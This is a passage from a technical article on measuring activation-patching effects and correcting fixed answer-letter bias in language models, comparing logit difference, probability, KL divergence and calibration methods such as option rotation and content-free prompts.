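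An intervention that lowers every question's margin by the same amount flips exactly the A answers whose margins were smaller than that amount. In the four-question example, a shift of 1.9 flips no answers, a shift of 2.1 flips one, and shifts of 2.7 and 4.3 both flip two. The flip rate therefore depends on the original margins as well as the strength of the intervention. Adding questions makes the flip rate change more smoothly only if some of the new margins are close to zero, which a large fixed preference prevents.

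Small effects are more common when components compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. At that rate, disabling a component that normally adds 1.0 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.3. A continuous measure can still detect that change, but a flip count would miss it unless the margin was already very small.

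### Apparent jumps in ability

Thresholds have caused a similar dispute about how abilities develop as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps from absent to present come from the choice of score. One common score takes the argmax over the answer options, giving a model 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

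*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the mechanism in general form. Let *Z_s* be a continuous score for a model of size *s*, and let τ be the threshold for success. A benchmark that counts successes reports

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

The underlying score can rise steadily with the logarithm of model size while *A_s* stays near its floor and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under either this multiple-choice score or one that requires the output to match the target exactly. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by applying a cutoff to a smoothly falling error. They did not claim that real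 jumps are impossible.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point. The Brier score had started to improve earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. A model can improve its score this way by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning anything about the answers. The same caution applies to any model with a fixed preference, because some continuous scores improve when that preference weakens.

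In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the final attention layer and output matrix in each, and trained them on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, and the other group scored 25% or more. The same two groups appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the accuracy threshold had not created them.

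*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token. These are weaker evidence of a sudden change than they look, because probability also rises steeply when a logit climbs steadily past its rivals. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the difference in log-probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For most of the grammatical phenomena it tested, this margin grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported sudden changes but not all. A sudden change in a model's top answer is therefore a good reason to check whether the margins changed gradually.

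### When the printed answer is what matters

One can object that people act on a model's answer and never see its margins. If a patch lowers the margin from 5.0 to 2.9 and the model still prints A, then under greedy decoding nothing has changed for the user. (Under sampling, something has: B's share of the label mass rises from 0.7% to 5.2%.)

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the experiment's purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. In exploratory work, researchers usually patch one component at a time, across the whole model, to find which ones might be involved. Few components are decisive by themselves, so the measure has to register partial effects. In confirmatory work, researchers test a hypothesis about which components produce a behaviour. They patch many components at once and check whether the behaviour changes or survives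 as predicted. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy can be a good measure at this stage, because researchers care, in a sense, about whether the model gets the question right.

The objection is therefore correct about claims such as "this patch changes the model's answer", which require the answer to flip. It is weak against the claim that a component contributes to the choice between A and B. A consistent shift in the margin between them is evidence for that claim even if the answer never changes, though controls still have to rule out other explanations.

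Confirmatory work is harder with a model that always answers A. In the four-question example, both patches move the margin across 3.5, so an experimenter using that cutoff would count two flips, even though the model would print A every time. It would be misleading to report those flips as changes in the model's answers, because they concern what someone can decode from the logits. To support a claim about printed answers, the experimenter has to repeat the patch on a prompt where the unpatched answers vary. Even then, the result applies to the new prompt, and the original one may involve different components.

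## Which continuous measures can replace it?

The logits from one forward pass are enough to compute many continuous measures, which can give different results for the effect of the same patch. Some depend on every token in the vocabulary, others only on the answer tokens. Some also respond much less to a change when one token already has a high probability.

### What each measure responds to

Let *z_c* be the logit of the correct answer and *z_w* the logit of the wrong one. The simplest measure is *z_c* by itself. The log probability subtracts a term that depends on the whole vocabulary:

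$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The probability *p_c* is the exponential of this. The share of the label mass, or renormalised probability, keeps only the set *K* of answer tokens in the denominator:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{z_k}}$$

The logit difference is *z_c* − *z_w*. Finally, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distribution *P* from an unpatched run with the distribution *Q* from a patched one:

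$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The three-token example from earlier had logits of 6 for A, 4 for B and 9 for "The". If A is the correct answer, five alterations to these logits change the measures as follows (the last column gives the divergence from the original distribution):

| Alteration | Logit of A | Log probability of A | Probability of A | A's share of label mass | Logit difference | KL divergence |
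|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A +2 | +2 | +1.74 | +22 points | +10 points | +2 | 0.169 |
| B −2 | 0 | +0.006 | +0.03 points | +10 points | +2 | 0.007 |
| A and B +2 | +2 | +1.71 | +21 points | 0 | 0 | 0.187 |
| "The" −2 | 0 | +1.71 | +21 points | 0 | 0 | 0.187 |

Adding 2 to every logit leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the logit of A still rises by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda call a single logit a somewhat unprincipled measure for this reason, though they find it tends to work in practice. Subtracting the mean of all the logits from the logit of A removes any such constant.

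The last two alterations make the model more likely to reply with a letter, but they don't affect its choice between the letters. The probability of A still rises by 21 points, almost as much as when A becomes more likely relative to B. When label mass is low, an experimenter who recorded only this probability could mistake a patch that changes the reply's format for one that carries the correct answer. Recording the logit difference or A's share of the label mass avoids this mistake.

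Lowering B's logit by 2 raises the logit difference by 2 but barely changes the probability or the KL divergence, because B was already improbable.

### Why the rest of the vocabulary cancels

The logit difference is also the difference between the two log probabilities. Write *S* for the sum of *e^z* over the whole vocabulary. Then

$$\log p_c - \log p_w = (z_c - \log S) - (z_w - \log S) = z_c - z_w$$

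Adding a constant *a* to every logit changes nothing, since

$$(z_c + a) - (z_w + a) = z_c - z_w$$

Some commercial interfaces return log probabilities, and an experimenter can compute the logit difference from them if both answers are in the returned list.

With two answer tokens, the share of the label mass is a function of the logit difference *d* alone:

$$q_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

For any one question, either number can be calculated from the other if the program stores enough decimal places. But their averages over many questions can lead to different conclusions.

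### How probability distorts a shift

Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 on each of two questions with two possible answers. On the first, it rises from −6 to −4, and the probability of the correct answer goes from 0.25% to 1.8%. On the second, it rises from −1 to 1, and the probability goes from 27% to 73%. The gains are 1.6 and 46 percentage points, so the second question accounts for 97% of the average gain.

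An average of probabilities gives most of its weight to questions on which the model is close to undecided. A model with a large fixed preference is close to undecided on few questions, so its average can depend on a handful of unusual ones.

The same distortion can make one layer look special. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several measures for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability, which then levelled off. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and showed none of the other changes.

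Log probability works well for improbable tokens but goes flat for probable ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. If the other logits stay the same, its own logit has to rise by 9.22, yet its log probability rises by only 0.01. They prefer the log-odds, which compare the token with everything else:

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j}$$

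The sum on the right does not include *z_c*, so raising *z_c* by any amount raises the log-odds by the same amount, whether the token starts at 1% or 99%. If there are only two tokens, the log-odds equal the logit difference. But in a real vocabulary, the sum also includes every token that isn't an answer. In the example above, lowering the logit of "The" by 2 would raise the log-odds of A without changing the logit difference between A and B.

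### Why logit differences nearly add up

Each component of a transformer adds a vector *r_i* to the hidden state, and the final hidden state *x* is the sum of these vectors. The logit difference is then

$$z_c - z_w = \frac{1}{s(x)} \sum_i (w_c - w_w) \cdot r_i$$

Here *w_c* and *w_w* are the rows of the output matrix for the two answers, including any fixed weights from the final normalisation, and *s(x)* is the number that normalisation divides the hidden state by. (Some versions also subtract a mean or add a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) If *s(x)* stayed the same, each component would contribute a fixed amount to the logit difference, and the amounts would add up exactly.

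Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentences about Mary and John, in which John's name occurs twice. A component that always lowered the logit of a repeated name by 1 would add 1 to the logit difference in favour of Mary, whatever the other components contributed. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" would depend on how high that probability already was, so the same component could look important in one run and negligible in another.

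The final normalisation makes the additivity inexact because *s(x)* depends on all the components together. In a simple example, the hidden state has two coordinates, the normalisation divides it by its length, and the logit difference is 10 times the first coordinate of the result. If one component adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the state is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the logit difference is 6. Without the second component, the state is (3, 0), its length is 3 and the logit difference is 10. Removing the second component therefore raises the logit difference by 4, even though that component contributes nothing along the direction that separates the answers.

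Wang and colleagues tested whether the effects of components add up in the chat versions of Llama 2. They asked the models to complete a factual sentence with one word and forbade a particular word, which was sometimes the correct answer. They replaced components' contributions to the final sum with those from a run in which the correct answer was forbidden, without letting later components respond. Replacing components together changed the log-odds by more than the sum of their individual effects. The two were close when few components were replaced, especially in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Since later components could not respond, the difference must come from the final normalisation or from the sum over other tokens in the log-odds.

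In ordinary patching, later components do respond to the patch, but the formula covers only what each component adds directly. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to answer as a certain kind of student, such as a "good student", and patched between runs that differed only in the adjective. Patching the early MLP layers consistently had a strong effect on the answer, but only MLP layers near the end of the network had a direct effect. A sum of direct contributions would have missed the early layers' effect, which was visible in the total shift in the logits.

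### What happened when researchers compared the measures

The choice between probability and logit difference can change which part of a model looks important. Meng et al. (2022) proposed that language models retrieve facts mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) re-examined this claim in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts.

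They used two methods to corrupt a prompt. Symmetric token replacement swaps the subject for a comparable one, for instance the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Gaussian noising keeps the words but adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda then restored MLP outputs from the clean run, five neighbouring layers at a time, at each token position. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

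| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only 22% more important by logit difference. With noising, the two measures disagree about whether the last subject token or the middle ones are more important. Zhang and Nanda report that the choice of measure also influenced the pattern in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Nobody knows the correct ratio for these models, so the comparison doesn't prove the logit difference right, but it shows that a strong concentration of effects measured by probability needs confirmation on the logit scale.

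The argument against probability is stronger when components work against the correct answer. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between token positions. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then by head within the layer), that lower the logit of the correct name in the Mary and John sentences. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would find them, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

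With token replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability by at least 0.027 to be detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. The logit difference detected both heads.

Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original correct name to 0.0005. The logit difference still detected both heads, but probability detected neither. The same problem applies to any model with very low label mass. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion, a patch that lowers it further will almost never change the probability noticeably.

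### Expressing a shift as a fraction

The fraction recovered divides a patch's shift by the gap between the two unpatched runs, and it works with any measure, not only the label margin. A value of 0 means the patched run matches the destination run, and 1 means it matches the source run. The value is negative when the patch shifts the measure away from the source run, and above 1 when it shifts the measure past the source run. Zhang and Nanda always apply this normalisation to the logit difference.

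The fraction has the same distortions as the measure used to compute it. Suppose the logit difference is −5 in the destination run and 5 in the source run. A patch that raises it to −2 recovers 30% of the gap by logit difference but only 11% by probability. A patch that raises it to 2 recovers 70% and 89%, respectively. Probability therefore understates the effect of a patch that falls short of the threshold and overstates the effect of one that passes it.

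A gap close to zero can produce huge values, as with the percentage decreases that Makelov and colleagues reported. Dividing the average shift by the average gap is safer than averaging the fractions for individual questions. The raw shifts should appear alongside the result, since a recovery of 80% could mean 4 units out of 5 or 0.08 out of 0.1.

Measures with similar names can have scales that go in opposite directions. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a "recovery score" that is 1 when no attention heads have been patched and 0 when all have, so a good ranking of heads makes the score fall quickly. It also uses the run with all attention heads patched as its endpoint, rather than a separate unpatched run.

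### The case for and against the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several measures, because they take little compute compared with the forward pass and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single one. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree, because it isolates the choice between specified answers, is roughly linear in what the components add, and registers partial effects. Their preference comes from experience with patching, and the arithmetic above supports each of these reasons.

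One weakness of the logit difference is that it doesn't show which answer changed. It can rise by 2 because the correct answer's logit rose, the wrong answer's fell, or both. These changes can come from different mechanisms, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers. In the three-token example, the log probability of A rises by 1.74 when A's logit rises by 2, but by only 0.006 when B's logit falls by 2. The check matters because general damage to the model can also raise the difference, by lowering the logit of a wrong answer that the corrupted run had made probable.

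Logit difference also has a weakness when researchers treat a higher value as a better result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, a program that searches for a circuit, a small part of a model that accounts for a behaviour. ACDC starts with the whole model and goes through its internal connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and keeps the replacement if the chosen measure worsens by less than a set threshold.

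Conmy and colleagues had an early version of the program maximise the logit difference on the Mary and John sentences, and the value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. The known circuit for the task has a logit difference of 3.55, and the full model averaged about 3.5 in the experiments of Makelov and colleagues. The reduced model could therefore favour the correct name more strongly than either the known circuit or the full model.

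Removing the components that push against the correct answer can raise a model's logit difference above its normal value. A search that maximises the logit difference can therefore discard these components, and ACDC failed to recover the negative heads when it used this measure. Zhang and Nanda did detect them, but they patched each head separately and looked for harmful effects as well as helpful ones, whereas ACDC counted the removal of a harmful head as an improvement.

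One could instead have the program match the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable, because the same component can look useful when the current difference is too low and dispensable when it is too high. The result then depends on the order in which the program tests the connections.

### KL divergence as the alternative

The KL divergence avoids overshooting because any departure from the full model's distribution increases it. It also doesn't require the experimenter to name a correct and a wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that other researchers had found by hand, and concluded that KL divergence was the "least flawed" measure they tried. It worked fairly well on every task except completing the documentation of a Python function, where a measure designed for the task did better. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the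 negative heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand may be incomplete, so they are an imperfect standard.

These results are compatible with Heimersheim and Nanda's advice, because the two measures suit different questions. KL divergence tests whether a reduced model still behaves like the original, while the logit difference tests whether a component affects the choice between A and B. KL divergence cannot show the direction of a change, and it includes changes unrelated to that choice.

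For a patch, Zhang and Nanda define the effect as the reduction in divergence from the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

This divergence shows whether the patch brings the model closer to its clean behaviour. If label mass is low, most of the divergence may come from tokens that aren't answers. In that case, one can first renormalise the probabilities over the answer tokens. In the three-token example, lowering B by 2 gives a divergence of 0.007 over the whole vocabulary and 0.13 over A and B alone.

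Renormalising doesn't solve another problem, which arises when the model is nearly certain of its answer. With two answers, a fall in the logit difference from 0 to −4 gives a divergence of 1.32. An equal fall from 8 to 4 gives only 0.016, because the model was almost certain before and after. A fall from 8 to −8, which reverses the answer, gives about 8. When a model is very confident, KL divergence is therefore rather like a flip count, since it is small for shifts that keep the answer and large for shifts that reverse it.

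Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) encountered a related problem in chain-of-thought mode. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, they tested whether a model takes its answer from its written reasoning or directly from the prompt. They blocked the answer's access to the prompt and measured the KL divergence between the answers with and without the block. In a model trained to repair faulty code, the divergence depended strongly, but not monotonically, on how certain the unblocked answer was. They suspect that large values partly reflected the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

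They switched to a gradient-based measure because it varied more smoothly. The gradients estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each input token. They kept KL divergence as a supplementary measure, partly because it can be computed without access to a model's weights. Their experiment blocked attention rather than copying activations, so it is only indirect evidence about patching, but the arithmetic of nearly certain answers is the same for both methods.

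### More than two answers

With four options, the experimenter has to choose what to compare the correct answer with. Poonia and Jain subtracted the change in the mean logit of all four options from the change in the correct option's logit. Because that mean includes the correct option, the result is three-quarters of what it would be against the mean of the three wrong options.

Other comparisons use the strongest rival or the pooled rest:

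$$z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k \qquad\qquad z_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

In both formulas, *k* runs over the answer tokens only. The margin over the strongest rival is positive exactly when the argmax over the answer tokens is correct, so it is a natural continuous counterpart of accuracy. The margin over the pooled rest is the log-odds of the correct option among the answer tokens. With four options, it is always lower than the margin over the strongest rival, by at most log 3, or about 1.1.

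Suppose the correct option has a logit of 5 and the others have 4, 1 and 0. A patch then lowers the last of these from 0 to −4:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four options | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Mean of the three wrong options | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Strongest rival | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled rest | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Both means rise considerably, even though the patch affected only an option the model was very unlikely to choose. But the mean is linear in the logits, so components' contributions to it nearly add up, which makes it useful for dividing an effect among components. The measure based on the strongest rival changes slope abruptly when the patch makes a different option the strongest. The pooled rest changes smoothly and gives little weight to implausible options, so it is a good default for describing how well the correct answer competes.

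Poonia and Jain also checked whether patching made the correct option rank highest of the four. They patched only questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other. A model that gives the same answer to everything would leave no such questions, so an experimenter would have to select prompt pairs by their logits or correct answers instead. Selecting by a change of answer would also have hidden the persona's small average effect. Over the whole question set, calling the student something negative instead of something positive lowered the mean probability of the correct option by only 0.0027, though the difference was statistically clear.

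If the answers are digits on a rating scale, the expected value uses their order:

$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, q_k$$

With the expected value of the rating, a shift from 6 to 7 counts for less than a shift from 6 to 9. But very different distributions can have the same expected value. For example, a model that always says 5 and one that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9 both score 5. The expected value also saturates. If a model gives 7 a probability of 99.5% and 8 the remaining 0.5%, raising the logit of 8 by 2 moves the expected value only from 7.005 to 7.036.

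One can avoid the saturation by fitting a straight line to the ten logits and recording its slope:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{9} (k - 4.5)\, z_k}{82.5}$$

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the slope, and a given change in the logits affects the slope equally however confident the model is. But very improbable digits count as much as probable ones. Recording both the slope and the expected value covers the weaknesses of each.

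### More than one spelling

When an answer has several spellings, such as "Yes", "yes" and either of them with a leading space, the experimenter should add their probabilities. On the logit scale, this means taking the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, or log-sum-exp:

$$z_{\text{Yes}} = \log \sum_{v \in \text{spellings}} e^{z_v}$$

The difference between two pooled logits is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' total probabilities. Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 5, " yes" has 4 and "No" has 5.2, and other spellings are negligible. Comparing only "Yes" and "No" gives −0.2, which favors No. The pooled logit for Yes is 5.31, which gives +0.11, so Yes is more probable. Averaging the two logits for Yes would give 4.5 and make the answer look weaker because it has a second spelling.

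Wang and colleagues allowed for this by counting every upper- and lower-case variant of the correct answer. The experimenter should fix the list of spellings before looking at the results and include the same variants for each answer. A longer list for Yes than for No would bias the readout toward Yes.

### Which measure suits which problem?

The table below applies these properties to the three forms of degeneracy. Whichever measure an experimenter chooses, the label mass still belongs beside it.

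| Measure | Same label on every question | Top token is not a permitted answer | Probabilities close to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Varies with the question around a constant offset | Ignores the other tokens | Does not saturate |
| Single logit | Varies, but also with shifts common to all tokens | Ignores the other tokens, but not common shifts | Does not saturate |
| Log probability | Nearly flat for a strongly favoured label, responsive for the other | Mixes the choice of answer with label mass | Flat near 1, responsive near 0 |
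| Probability | Compressed when the preference is strong | Close to 0 throughout | Flat |
| Share of label mass | Compressed when the preference is strong | Ignores the other tokens | Flat |
| Expected value over digits | Compressed when one digit dominates | Ignores the other tokens | Flat |
| KL divergence over the vocabulary | Shows the size of a change, not its direction | Mostly reflects tokens that are not answers | Small unless the answer reverses |
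| Fraction recovered, from the logit difference | Cancels a preference that is equal in all runs | Ignores the other tokens | Does not saturate, but needs a clear gap between the unpatched runs |

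## How is a fixed preference separated from the signal?

The fixed preference *b* cancels out of the shift a patch causes in the margin, so many experiments don't require an estimate of it. An experimenter has to estimate *b* to make a claim about the level of the margin, for example that the model favours a certain option or that it can tell right answers from wrong ones 80% of the time.

### Swapping two options

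The most direct method is to ask each two-option question twice, exchanging the contents of A and B the second time. The preference for A stays the same, but the content now pulls the other way. If the first order gives a margin of *b* + *s*, the swapped order gives *b* − *s*, and so

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{swapped}}}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{d_{\text{first}} + d_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

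In the earlier four-question example, the third question had a margin of 2.6, and B was correct. Suppose its margin is 4.4 after the swap. Then *s* is −0.9 and *b* is 3.5. The model answers A both times, so it picks opposite contents, and its printed answers don't show which content it prefers. But the margin is higher when A labels the correct content, so the model leans towards the correct answer.

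The two orders should be averaged on the logit scale. This gives a margin of −0.9, which corresponds to a 71% share for the correct content. Averaging the correct content's two shares instead (6.9% in the first order and 98.8% in the second) gives 53%, which would make the model look almost undecided.

The letter A is listed first in both orders, so this *b* combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the first position. The swap removes both preferences but does not separate them.

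### Rotating a longer list

With four options, the equivalent is to run the question in four orders, each time moving every option along by one place, so that each option appears once behind each letter. Minder and colleagues scored their models, which strongly favoured the first letter, in this way. For each order *r*, they ran one forward pass and read the log probability of each letter, counting the spellings with and without a leading space. They then added up the four values that belonged to each option *o*:

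$$T(o) = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r\big[(o - r) \bmod 4\big]$$

Here *ℓ_r*[*j*] is the log probability of the *j*-th letter in order *r*, counting from 0. The model's choice is the option with the highest total. Option 2, for example, is labelled C, B, A and D in turn.

They write that the sum cancels the preference exactly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove this for the case where the logit of option *i* in place *j* is a content score *c_i* plus a place score *b_j*. Its log probability in order *r* is then

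$$c_i + b_j - \log Z_r$$

where *Z_r* is the softmax denominator for that order. Over *K* orders, option *i* occupies every place once, so its total is *K* times *c_i* plus the sum of all the place scores, minus the sum of all the log *Z_r*. The last two terms are the same for every option, which leaves only the content scores to decide the ranking.

Averaging probabilities lacks this property, and with three or more options it can change the winner. Suppose the contents of options A, B and C give them weights (*e* raised to the logit) of 1, 1.1 and 0.1, and that being listed first, second or third multiplies an option's weight by 10, 5 or 1. B has the best content, but over the three rotations of the order A, B, C, the mean probability is 47.5% for A and 46.3% for B.

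Minder and colleagues checked their protocol on a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 240 questions. Accuracy was 92.5% using the summed log probabilities and 90.8% using the letters the model wrote. This suggests that the protocol doesn't lower scores. The check can't show that the protocol recovers the right choice from a model that always picks the first letter, because that model's written letters can't serve as a standard for comparison.

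An experiment on small, damaged models is closer to that case. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) simulated storing the weights of Qwen3-0.6B with only 4 bits each, which left the model with a strong preference for certain positions in the list of options. Asked what would be most useful at home in a power failure, the damaged model picked whichever option came first in all four orders. Averaged over those orders, its probabilities still favored flashlights and extra batteries, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up. Khan and colleagues chose this example by a rule that required the average to be right, so it only illustrates the mechanism. Over 1,200 questions, averaging four orders raised the damaged model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and the undamaged model's from 49.4% to 54.8%.

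Rotation doesn't always improve accuracy. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of all 11 models on two tasks with 20 options, by an average of 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points. On a public benchmark of mixed decisions, it made no measurable difference for any of eight models.

A majority vote over several option orders can correct a mild preference for one letter. In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) found that his question-answering system had chosen D for 22 of 50 questions. He asked each question in three orders and took the majority answer, which changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. A vote can't correct a fixed preference, because it uses only the top answer from each order. If a model always picks A, a full rotation puts each option at A once, so every option gets one vote and the result is a tie.

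### Subtracting an estimated preference

Rotation multiplies the number of forward passes by the number of options. Estimating the preference once and subtracting it from the scores for every question takes less compute.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimated a model's fixed preference with a content-free prompt, one whose input should favour no answer. They gave GPT-3 two reviews labelled Negative and Positive, followed by "N/A" in place of the review to classify. GPT-3 assigned Positive 61.8% of the total probability of the two labels. Their correction divides each label's probability by its content-free value. On the logit scale, this subtracts log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the margin between Positive and Negative on every real review.

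The correction often improved accuracy considerably. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it stayed at 57.8%, and a few results got slightly worse. The filler also matters. On movie reviews with one worked example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three fillers.

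A filler meant to be content-free can still carry content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that, in a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, using "N/A" for both the sentence and the question biases the model towards yes, presumably because the two match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that a single random English word worked better than "N/A" for one model, and that random words from the task's own texts worked better still. An instruction-tuned model may also respond to an empty question by asking for the missing text, so the total probability of the labels on the content-free prompt needs checking before anyone relies on the margin between them.

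Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, avoid fillers by estimating the preference from real questions. They rotate the options of a small sample, perhaps 5% of the test set, and average the log probabilities by letter instead of by option. Every option passes behind every letter, so the content contributes equally to all four averages, leaving the preference for each letter *k*:

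$$P_{\text{prior}}(k) = \operatorname{softmax}_k \left( \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r[k] \right)$$

They average this label prior over the sample and divide it out of the probabilities on the remaining questions, which need only one pass each. For 1,000 four-option questions, this takes 1,150 passes instead of 4,000. With two options, the method is equivalent to averaging *b* over some swapped questions and subtracting that average from the margins of the other questions.

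A prior estimated on one subject also reduced the bias on others, although accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues advise re-estimating the prior when the subject changes. A change to the prompt is also a reason to re-estimate it, since one of their models, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, was biased against C with no worked examples and towards it with five. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that worked examples can add bias, for instance when their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

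The estimate that takes the least compute is the mean margin over the questions already scored, which is then subtracted from each question's margin. It needs no extra runs. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this, dividing out the average share of each label, and note that it lowers accuracy when the correct answers are very uneven. The four-question example shows why. Its mean margin is 3.5, but without question 4 the mean is 4.0, because two of the three remaining questions pull towards A. The correction would then remove the extra 0.5 as if it were preference, although it is signal.

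### A score that needs no cutoff

One can also measure the signal without estimating *b*. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is A has a higher label margin than a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is B. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_A n_B} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} \left( \mathbf{1}[d_i > d_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[d_i = d_j] \right)$$

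Here *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of questions of each kind. A value of 0.5 means the margins don't separate the two kinds, 1 means they separate them perfectly, and 0 means they separate them perfectly but in reverse order. In the example, the margins 5.0 and 4.4 both exceed 2.6 and 2.0, so the AUROC is 1 while the accuracy is 50%. Adding a constant to all four margins doesn't change how they compare, so the score stays the same. An uneven mix of A and B questions doesn't bias it either.

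Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which the cutoff hid most of the signal. With one prompt for movie reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews. Raising the cutoff to 68% gave 94% accuracy.

AUROC shows how well the margins rank the questions. It doesn't show which answers the model would print or where to put a cutoff for new questions. It also compares different questions, so it mixes the signal with anything else that makes their margins differ. When each question has been run in both orders, a paired score avoids this problem. The score is the share of questions whose margin is higher in the order where A is correct.

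### When the preference depends on the content

All these methods assume that the preference adds to the signal and doesn't change with the content. They differ in how widely the preference has to stay the same:

| Method | Forward passes | Where *b* must be the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 2 per question | Both orders of a question |
| Rotation | 1 per option per question | All rotations of a question |
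| Content-free prompt | 1 per question, plus a few | The content-free prompt and all questions |
| Label prior from a rotated sample | 1 per question, plus the rotations of the sample | All questions |
| Mean margin | 1 per question | All questions, with balanced correct answers |
| AUROC | 1 per question | All questions |

With two options, swapping their order gives a separate *b* for each question, which tests whether *b* is roughly constant across questions. If the values cluster around 3.5, subtracting a constant is reasonable. If *b* is 2 on short questions and 5 on long ones, subtracting a constant will give the wrong correction for both, but swapping still works as long as *b* is the same in both orders of each question.

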